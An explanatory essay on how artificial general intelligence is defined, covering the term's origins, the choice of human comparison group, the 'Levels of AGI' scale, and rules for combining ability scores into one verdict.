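# Defining artificial general intelligence: human-level thresholds, exclusions and conditions

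## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad competence, rather than one that does a single job well. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster may be unable to book a train ticket. An AGI could do both, and many other tasks. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. People disagree about how broad and how good its competence has to be.

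The dispute matters in practice because the definition determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the timing of this announcement affects company valuations, triggers or delays regulation, and changes public research priorities.

Writers have defined AGI in two ways. Some use a threshold definition, which sets a single level of performance, usually a human one, and counts a machine as AGI once it reaches it. Others add exclusions or conditions. An exclusion leaves out some ability, task or property, so that the machine need not have a body, for instance. A condition specifies how the machine must perform, perhaps without help or below a certain cost. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because no one can apply a threshold without first deciding whether the machine needs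 a body and whether it may have help.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each upset the military balance between states. Gubrud used it for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and people could use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

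Gubrud follows this human yardstick with an exclusion. Such systems may copy the design of the brain but do not have to, and they need not be "conscious" or have any other competence that is "not strictly relevant to their application". He could exclude so much because his examples are all practical tasks. Someone who wants a machine to run a mine or a factory, pilot an aircraft, analyse intelligence data or plan a battle does not need it to have an inner life.

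Gubrud's definition combines properties of the machine itself, its complexity and speed, with its usefulness to people in places such as a factory. A machine can meet the second criterion without the first, since one far simpler than a brain might run the factory perfectly well. Gubrud put use first, writing that what matters is that the systems can replace human brains in such tasks. He also expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence, so he did not picture a machine matching a person on every ability at once.

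Later writers have tended to quote the human-level threshold and omit the exclusion. METR quotes only the first sentence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, does the same and also omits the words "industrial or military". Anyone who knows the 1997 text only from such quotations would take it for a plain threshold definition.

The term entered wide use separately, through a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Legg did not know of the 1997 paper, and Goertzel heard of it only some years later. Burnell and colleagues, who include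 Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel puts it at "2002 or so". The book has a 2007 copyright, but the hardcover was on sale from the end of November 2006. In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had no name before and that they were naming it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured an existing term, "strong AI". Goertzel disliked its implication that all other AI was weak. Philosophers also already used the phrase for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one, and the new name avoided that argument.

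The book's own definition nevertheless differs from the 1997 one. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems unknown at the time of its creation. The definition doesn't mention humans, and it requires self-understanding, which Gubrud would have counted only where the job called for it. The two founding texts therefore differ on whether to measure AGI against humans and on what the machine may lack.

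### Six choices inside one sentence

In conversation, people might define AGI as a machine that is "as good as a human at most cognitive tasks". Aguilera Briones examines a similar definition and finds three unstated parameters: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Separating out the remaining judgements brings the total to six.

A definition of AGI first has to settle which tasks count. Calling them "cognitive" doesn't settle this, because surgery and calming a frightened child are both partly cognitive. The definition also has to settle whether the tasks are ones the machine has met before. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, collect eight senses of "generality" from the machine-learning literature. In one, a general system performs many predefined tasks; in another, people can train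 it for any task. A machine that had ten thousand skills but couldn't learn another would be general only in the first of these senses.

A definition also has to specify the comparison class, which is the group of humans against whom the machine is measured, and the level the machine has to reach within that group. A percentile means little without the comparison class. Suppose the task is translating Finnish, and the machine has to do better than 99 in 100 of all adults on Earth. Fewer than one adult in a thousand speaks Finnish, so a machine with a phrasebook would probably pass. The same machine would fail badly against professional translators, even if it only had to reach their median.

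The combination rule turns results on many tasks into one verdict. If the rule requires success at "most" tasks, the verdict depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a machine can do 60 of 100 tasks. It passes by simple count, but if the other 40 tasks fill 70 per cent of people's working hours, it fails when tasks are weighted by time. A stricter definition might require success at every task.

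The sentence doesn't specify any conditions, so the machine might have the internet, ten attempts, an unlimited budget and a person who catches its mistakes. Burnell and colleagues propose giving humans and machines the same instructions, answer format and access to external tools. They also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

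The sentence also excludes two kinds of work. "Cognitive" rules out physical work, and "most" rules out up to half of what remains without specifying which parts. The second exclusion is easy to overlook. A machine that could not remember yesterday's conversation might still qualify if memory were among the unspecified parts.

Even a more careful definition leaves gaps. For its briefing, METR counts a system as AGI if it "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" and does that work as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that take several months. The table compares that wording with the conversational sentence and the 1997 text.

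| Choice | "As good as a human at most cognitive tasks" | Gubrud | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cognitive tasks, no list | Industrial and military operations that need a human intelligence | Non-physical work, including months-long projects |
| Comparison class | "A human" | "The human brain" | Experts |
| Level | Equal | Equal or better | Expert level |
| Combination rule | More than half, weighting unstated | Essentially every phase of operations | The vast majority, weighting unstated |
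| Conditions | None | Speed at least that of a brain | Little human help, if "automates" means that |
| Exclusions | Physical tasks and an unnamed minority | Consciousness, likeness to the brain, irrelevant competence | Physical work and an unnamed minority |

Different definitions of AGI can produce opposite verdicts on the same system. Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to assess the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on depth and breadth of capability, a battery of psychological tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was indeterminate under economic definitions because nobody had supplied evidence about machines replacing labour. These verdicts are limited by the fact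 that one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. They also do not carry over to the systems of 2026, since the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

Aguilera Briones also argues that better evidence about capabilities won't necessarily end such disagreement, because the definitions reflect different values. That seems right for machines with uneven abilities, but less convincing for the most capable ones. Few of these definitions would exclude a machine that learned any job faster than the best human and then did it better, alone and for less money, so the wording matters most for the wide range of machines below that level.

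### Choosing a definition for a purpose

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had similar trouble with the word "probability" when he was trying to put probability theory on firm foundations. His method, explication, replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one made for a stated purpose. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang recounts Carnap's four requirements for the replacement and applies them to intelligence. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for further work, and simple.

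Similarity constrains a definition in two ways. Wang points out that a definition of intelligence that a normal human could not meet would describe something else, and that one tied to peculiarly human traits would rule out machine intelligence from the start. Some definitions of AGI have the first problem because they require a system to match the best specialist in every field. No person has ever done that, so the standard is far from "human-level", though the concept may be useful for other purposes.

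Fruitfulness affects what a definition excludes. According to Wang, a working definition separates the features of human intelligence that builders need to reproduce from those they can omit as irrelevant. On that view, every usable definition contains exclusions, and authors differ only in how many they write down. The four requirements also conflict, because a simpler definition may be less fruitful and a more exact one may stray from ordinary usage. Wang concedes that researchers weight the requirements subjectively. They can still use Carnap's stated purpose to argue for the weights they choose.

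People use definitions of AGI for several purposes, including judging claims and forecasting. A definition used to judge claims, such as those made in September 2026 that AGI has arrived, needs above all to be exact. Its criteria also have to be public before the results are in, or the claimant can choose them afterwards. Forecasters need a definition that describes an event observers can recognise and date. Their threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as it stays the same from one survey to the next.

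Another purpose of a definition is to give people a shared vocabulary, and a loose definition is often enough for that. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, responds to the complaint that the term is too ill-defined to discuss. It notes that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a dictionary definition helps people check that they mean the same concept but gives them nothing to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a loose definition helps even with shared understanding. They think the familiar word creates an illusion of consensus, and that researchers would do better to drop AGI as a goal and name several specific goals instead. Their objection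 is strongest when people set research agendas and weaker in ordinary conversation, where people can ask each other what they mean.

The remaining purpose is to trigger precautions, which may be a law, a security measure or a company's own rule, when AGI is near or present. Timing matters more here than matching ordinary usage. A sensible drafter accepts some false alarms, even though they waste money and cause delay, because a missed alarm may leave a dangerous system without safeguards.

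A definition that suits one of these purposes can suit another much less well. METR's list of definitions in circulation includes one based on $100 billion in profit, a figure that TechCrunch reported in December 2024 as the basis of a financial definition shared by Microsoft and OpenAI. This definition works well for settling a contract because accountants can check it and neither party has to argue about which humans or which tasks to use as the standard. Forecasters could use it too, but they would have to predict prices and competition as well as technology.

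The profit definition would be a poor trigger for precautions. Suppose a company finishes a system in 2030 that can do any expert's desk work. It uses the system only in-house for a year, starts selling access in 2031, and reaches $100 billion in total profit in 2033. Under the profit definition, AGI arrives in 2033, so a government that had tied its security rules to that definition would act three years late. The definition could also be met too early, since a company might earn the same sum from a very popular product with narrow abilities.

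A drafter who wanted early warning might instead have the rules apply as soon as independent testers cannot rule out that a system could do most expert desk work. That wording would probably have covered the system in 2030. But it would be a poor way to judge whether AGI had arrived, because a system could meet it just by being hard to test.

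## Which humans the machine is compared with

Some definitions of AGI compare the machine with an expert, while others use the average adult, the best living specialist or a whole profession working together. Depending on the choice, "human-level" medical ability could mean anything from knowing what is in a first-aid leaflet to doing more than present-day medicine can.

### One diagnosis, six standards

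Suppose a machine has to diagnose a patient from their symptoms, medical history and test results. The median adult has no medical training. They can recognise a cold and know that crushing chest pain calls for an ambulance, but they can't interpret much of a blood test. A machine could match them with very little medical knowledge.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares the machine with a well-educated adult instead. This raises the threshold less than it seems to, at least for diagnosis, because a degree in law or history teaches people to look things up and weigh evidence but not to diagnose.

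The threshold is much higher when the machine is compared with skilled professionals. In medicine, for example, it has to match the median doctor. The comparison also has to specify which doctors and under what conditions they work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists diagnosing cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* among the tasks on which AI has crossed "the expert baseline". The humans in that comparison were generalist physicians working without a search engine, and the result comes from an AI vendor's preprint. A machine that beats generalists under those restrictions might still be worse than the specialist they would normally refer the patient to.

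The top one per cent could mean the top one per cent of doctors, whose colleagues send them cases nobody else can solve. The top one per cent of all adults would be a far lower standard because, as with translating Finnish, so few adults have the skill.

If the standard is any human, the machine has to match whoever is best at each case, perhaps a parasitologist for one patient and a geneticist for the next. All humans together set a higher standard, because they can cooperate, for example to work out the cause of a disease that no one has described before. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve this standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far beyond human-level AGI. Their ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish in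 perhaps a tenth of the time.

The six standards differ so much because diagnosis is a rare skill. Nearly everyone can follow a spoken story, so the median adult is already a fairly high standard for that task, and using a professional instead wouldn't raise it much. "Human level" is therefore reasonably clear for common abilities but very unclear for the specialised ones that employers pay for.

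One way to narrow the gap is to compare the machine with an ordinary adult who has had the relevant training. This separates what people can learn from what they happen to have studied. It works well for learning a new language, since researchers can recruit ordinary adults and teach them one for a few months, but badly for diagnosis, because medical schools select their students and few people of average ability complete the course.

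### The "Levels of AGI" scheme

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, is the best-known attempt to put several of these standards on one scale. It grades systems on two axes. Performance (depth) is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth) is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

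| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
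| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group therefore changes from an unskilled human at Level 1 to skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4 and everyone at Level 5.

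"Levels of AGI" does not always follow its own rule. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. That compares it with the general public, most of whom can't draw well. Under the rule, DALL-E 2 would have had to match the top tenth of illustrators.

A machine must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level as a general system, and it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues were describing current models as superhuman in many respects, though still not general enough to count as AGI.

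The scheme rests on six principles drawn from a review of nine earlier definitions and tests. A definition should be based on what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It should require both generality and performance, so a chatbot that will discuss anything but is often wrong would not qualify. It should cover cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.

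Under the other principles, showing that the system can do the tasks should be enough evidence, even if legal or ethical objections keep it out of use. The tasks should resemble ones people value in real life, even where those are harder to score than an exam. And a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint, much as engineers grade the automation of cars.

Grading AGI by levels puts rival definitions on one scale. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the best language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues placed the definition behind that claim at the Emerging level, an older one by Shane Legg at Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter, which asks for systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", at Exceptional. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI exists may agree about what the machines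 can do but differ over which level to call AGI.

The scheme lacked data on people. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* pointed out that the paper gave no method for establishing the human benchmarks. The paper also called its own placements approximate. In 2023, "90th percentile of skilled adults" was mostly an informed guess rather than a measurement.

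Morris and colleagues have since renamed Level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso". Later papers that some of them co-wrote make a bigger change, to the comparison class. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill that a task requires.

Genewein and colleagues, who also include Legg, define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate it with "Competent AGI". But the earlier scale defined Competent as the median of skilled adults, so in the diagnosis example the comparison changes from a doctor to a passer-by. Genewein and colleagues also raise the top of the scale by requiring ASI to beat large groups of experts, not only individual experts.

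Public announcements make the standard even less clear. When Google (2025) introduced a DeepMind paper on AGI safety, it described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The paper itself is about Exceptional AGI, which must match the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have imagined a much weaker machine.

### Definitions that no human meets

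Writers who describe a machine that can do "anything any human can do" usually mean anything that at least one human can do. The machine must then match the best mathematician at mathematics, the best novelist at fiction and the best diagnostician at diagnosis, and no individual human comes close to that. The phrase could also mean only the few things that every human can do.

Critics of such definitions object, much as Wang does, that a test no normal person could pass must be testing for something else. They also think the wording misleads the public. Someone who hears that machines are far from "human level" will probably assume they are far from matching ordinary people, when the missing ability may be one that only a few geniuses have.

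Perhaps no single person could meet the standard. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can be in tension. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

Much lower thresholds also exclude most people. Suppose a definition lists ten abilities and requires an above-median score on every one. If the abilities were unrelated, a person's chance of passing would be one half to the tenth power, or about 1 in 1,000. The actual chance is higher because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a joint normal distribution and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, 1 in 11 people would pass, so a machine that met the definition would meet a standard that about nine in ten people fail.

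Competent AGI sets a higher standard than this, despite its modest name. Its median comes from a different group of skilled adults for each task. The machine therefore has to combine abilities that no one person has, matching the median doctor, tax lawyer, Finnish translator and so on across most cognitive work.

Defenders of the high bar can reply that AGI's importance never depended on its resembling one person. Many of the hopes and fears about AGI concern machines that could produce new vaccines and scientific theories. These come from unusual people and large organisations, and a machine limited to what the median adult can do would not produce them.

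Machines can also use a breadth of skills in a way that people, who need only one career each, cannot. Genewein and colleagues note that operators can copy a digital system with everything it has learned, and that the copies can share new experience. If one system had the skills of every profession, its owner could staff an entire company with copies of it.

This reply gives a good reason to track the higher standard but a weaker reason to call it "human-level". Genewein and colleagues think a system that performed at expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. METR's definition sets a similar bar for AGI.

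Legg has given the two standards separate names. In a December 2025 interview reported by The Decoder, he described "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He expected full AGI to follow three to six years after minimal AGI. Two names seem better than one, because readers of an announcement that used them would at least know which standard the machine had met.

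### Whether fixing a sample is enough

A more radical objection is that no group of humans can serve as a reference point. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that people vary too much in their abilities, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. On this view, saying that a machine performs "at the level of a human" has no definite meaning.

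Majumdar's objection applies to the phrase "human level" on its own, but not to a percentile in a published sample. Once researchers have tested a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks, the claim that a machine outperforms 60 per cent of the group is definite, however varied the group is. A percentile even depends on that variety, since it would be meaningless if everyone scored the same.

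A single sample can't cover every skill, however. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include only a handful of doctors, far too few to identify the median doctor, let alone the best one. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities. They considered requiring a machine to match the highest score in the sample, but noted that it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. The threshold could be lower simply because one exceptional person wasn't in the sample.

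Researchers could recruit a different group for each skill, but then the scores no longer share a scale. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this difficulty, comparing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on competition mathematics and visual puzzles. In mathematics the model scored 13.2 points against a human average of 6.24, which is 1.99 standard deviations higher and roughly in the top 3 per cent. On the puzzles it scored 41 per cent against a human average of 64.2 per cent, which is 1.02 standard deviations lower and roughly in the bottom 16 per cent.

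The mathematics comparison used experts, while the puzzle comparison used a general human average. Against ordinary adults, the model would almost certainly have ranked even higher in mathematics, and the gap between its two abilities would have looked wider. The figures were meant only to illustrate the method. Anyone who uses the method to judge whether a system is AGI will have to choose between one sample for every task, which gives little information about rare skills, and samples matched to each task, which make scores hard to compare across skills.

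A sample of people also goes out of date, because what people can do changes over time. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan observed in Scientific American that children who learn basic programming and teenagers who pass calculus can do things that people a few hundred years ago could not. People have since accumulated knowledge and spend less time learning to grow food, and he doesn't think the new abilities make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

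The human baseline also depends on which tools people may use. Morris and colleagues suggest that testers may want to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Genewein and colleagues point out that people allowed to use any technology they can invent could match an ASI by building one first. Their standard for ASI therefore restricts the human experts to the technology of 2010. They also considered a test with no fixed human score, under which a system would count as ASI if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its performance. They kept the 2010 standard, partly because the alternative could be considerably harder to meet.

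Majumdar also argues that humans are not general in any formal sense, whichever people are chosen as the baseline. They are adapted to the narrow range of tasks that their environment and culture happen to require, and they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine. Matching them would show that a machine is good at what people are good at, which may be all that someone automating an office needs to know. It wouldn't show that the machine could cope with tasks unlike any that people do.

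## How separate abilities are combined into one verdict

A machine usually does better than the people it is compared with at some things and worse at others. The rule for combining results determines how far a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. *A Definition of AGI*, a recent test battery, adds its results into a single score. Another recent battery, from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports ten separate results and no total.

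### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the model of human intelligence behind most major IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds test scores that rise and fall together and infers a smaller set of underlying abilities from them. The theory has dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, around 16 broad abilities above them, and a single general factor, g, at the top.

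The battery covers ten domains based on these broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. A score of 100 per cent means AGI and corresponds to an educated adult who has mastered everything in the battery, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, scored well below this.

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
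|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing a list, sound or image | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
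| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is worth ten points, split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. GPT-5 earned half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full points for the other three. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people infer an unstated rule for sorting cards after being told only whether each attempt was right.

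Graders award the points by hand. The battery gives task descriptions with examples, and anyone can grade a system on them using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training a model on the exact questions. But two careful graders could reach different totals, so a gap of a few points between systems may not reflect a real difference in ability. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing AGI benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

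Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. A tester might ask the system to name a person it met yesterday, summarise the ending of a draft it read the day before, or follow a formatting rule it learned earlier in the week. A system that can't do this must relearn the context in every conversation. Developers have workarounds, such as giving the model a long record of past exchanges, but the paper treats these as compensating for the missing ability rather than supplying it.

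In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. He also guessed that even 100 per cent would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

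### Averages, minimums and a missing memory

The total is an arithmetic mean, so losing ten points on memory lowers it as much as losing ten on speed. For example, a system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory has a total of 90. It can match an educated adult for an afternoon but retains nothing the next day. A system that scores 70 on all ten has a total of only 70. It is mediocre at everything but lacks none of the abilities.

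The arithmetic mean puts A ahead by 90 to 70. The minimum, or weakest score, puts B ahead by 70 to 0. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A's zero makes its product zero, so B again leads by 70 to 0.

This example makes the geometric mean look stricter than it is. If A's memory score rose from 0 to 3, its geometric mean would be just over 70, higher than B's, even though its memory would still be almost useless. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, penalises low scores more heavily.

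| Combination rule | System A | System B | Memory score A needs to overtake B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 70 | None, already ahead |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 | About 3 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 70 | About 19 |
| Minimum | 0 | 70 | More than 70 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places all four rules on one scale. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

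M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting it to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1 to avoid picking a single rule. On this measure GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7. Their arithmetic means in his paper are 58 and 27, and the GPT-5 figure is one point above the current published one. System A would get about 38 and system B 70.

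He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. In people, a poor working memory limits reasoning, and in engineered systems the weakest component often limits the whole. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar point by comparing intelligence to an engine. It also warns that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage, which describes system A, would have a form of amnesia, and it recommends publishing the whole profile beside the total. That warning is hard to reconcile with using an arithmetic mean as the headline score.

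However, the stricter scores can depend heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with 0.0001 per cent and gets an overall score of 16 per cent. Replacing it with 1 per cent would give about 39 per cent, although no realistic memory test could measure the difference between the two values.

He also notes that GPT-5's 24 per cent is fairly close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. GPT-4's 7 per cent is also close to its 6 per cent on another reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because it rests on two models and two different tests. ARC-AGI-2 also measures the share of marks on a set of puzzles, whereas the 24 per cent represents a share of an educated adult's abilities.

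The choice of rule greatly affects measured progress. Fourati models a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 while everything else stays the same. The arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. A developer could raise the arithmetic mean by working on vision or speed instead, but would start with memory to raise the geometric mean.

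The effect on the verdict is much smaller. The battery caps every domain at 10 points, so superhuman mathematics earns no extra points and a total of 100 per cent requires full marks in every domain. A system with full marks scores 100 per cent under all four rules, so the verdicts can differ only if the pass mark is lower. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, system A would pass under the arithmetic mean and fail under the other three.

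The same issue arises inside each domain. GPT-5's reasoning score of 70 per cent is a weighted average of five narrower scores. When Fourati recalculates it as a weighted geometric mean, it falls to 19 per cent because GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, an ability worth 1 of the 100 points overall.

### Whether every ability should count equally

*A Definition of AGI* weights the domains equally to reward breadth, but acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting is itself a strong claim. Under equal weighting, a complete lack of lasting memory counts as no worse than extreme slowness, even though a slow system can still learn and build on what it has learned.

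The total under equal weights also depends on how the list divides abilities. Reynolds points out that CHC theory has a single broad factor for long-term storage and retrieval, which the battery splits into two domains. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 61 per cent.

His alternative is to weight each ability by its centrality, roughly how much the rest of the mind depends on it. Ideally researchers would measure this by impairing one ability and seeing how far the others fell. They can't ethically do that to people, and it is difficult with AI models that they can test only from outside. He therefore starts from two substitutes. One is an ability's g-loading, which measures how strongly it correlates with the general factor in human tests, and the other is a judgement about which abilities provide the foundation for others.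 The weight of ability i is

wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

where gᵢ is its share of the g-loadings, sᵢ is its share of the structural scores, and λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Reynolds wants testers to publish the results across this range next to the equally weighted score, so that readers can see how much depends on the weights.

He gives one illustrative set of weights: 14 per cent for reasoning, 13 each for general knowledge and mathematics, 12 for working memory, 12 for reading and writing combined, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6 for speed.

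These weights do not solve the problem that prompted them. Memory storage counts for less than under equal weights, so system A's score rises from 90 to 93. GPT-5's score also rises, from 57 to about 64 per cent, because the academic subjects in which it already did well count for more. A weighted average would rank A below B only if memory carried more than 30 per cent of the total weight. Someone who considers lasting memory indispensable would do better to set a minimum score for it.

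Human g-loadings may also be a poor guide to machines, since they describe how abilities vary together among people. Reynolds accepts this and hopes that experiments on AI systems will eventually provide a replacement. Until then, equal weights are useful in practice because nobody can adjust them to favour a particular system.

### Testing whether abilities last

The other half of the proposal deals with memory more successfully. Reynolds regards intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a concept that philosophers of science apply to biological species. Members of a species share many traits because mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep them together. On this view, a generally intelligent system needs both the abilities and the mechanisms that maintain them. If a model scored 70 per cent on reasoning one day and 30 per cent on similar problems the next, the first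 result would greatly overstate what it could do.

He therefore asks testers to repeat the battery after delays of up to a week, with rephrased questions, and with aids such as search tools weakened or removed. They would then calculate three indices, each between 0 and 1:

- Profile stability measures how closely the pattern of strengths and weaknesses matches the original one.
- Durable learning measures how much newly taught material the system retains in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days.
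- Error decay measures how far the system reduces its mistakes over about five attempts with feedback, with a penalty for attempts that make things worse.

Combined stability is the geometric mean of the three scores. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 would get about 0.54, compared with 0.67 under an ordinary average. Reynolds suggests, for example, that regulators might designate a system as general-purpose only if its weighted ability score exceeded 90 per cent and its combined stability exceeded 0.9. System A would meet the first requirement with 93 per cent but almost certainly fail the second, because it would retain almost nothing of what it was taught.

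As he acknowledges, profile stability relies on correlation, so a system whose scores all fell by half would still appear perfectly stable. Testers therefore have to report the average drop separately. A larger limitation is that he presents no results from real systems, so nobody yet knows what a good stability score would be. He does make falsifiable predictions, including that when two systems have similar totals, the more stable one will be more consistent and more successful at long tasks within six months of deployment.

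### A profile with no total

Burnell and colleagues do not combine the results for different abilities. Their framework has ten faculties. They regard eight as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

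The choice of which abilities to list affects how capable a system looks, even if the scores are never added up. In *A Definition of AGI*, general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are three of the ten domains, and GPT-5 earns 29 of its 57 points from them. Burnell and colleagues include these subjects within broader faculties and list attention, metacognition and social cognition separately. Planning is worth 1 point in 100 in *A Definition of AGI*, while in their list it is one of six components of executive functions. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately.

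The protocol has three stages. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks, including some that isolate a single faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should be private so the model can't have seen the answers in training. An independent body should audit both the tasks and the results.

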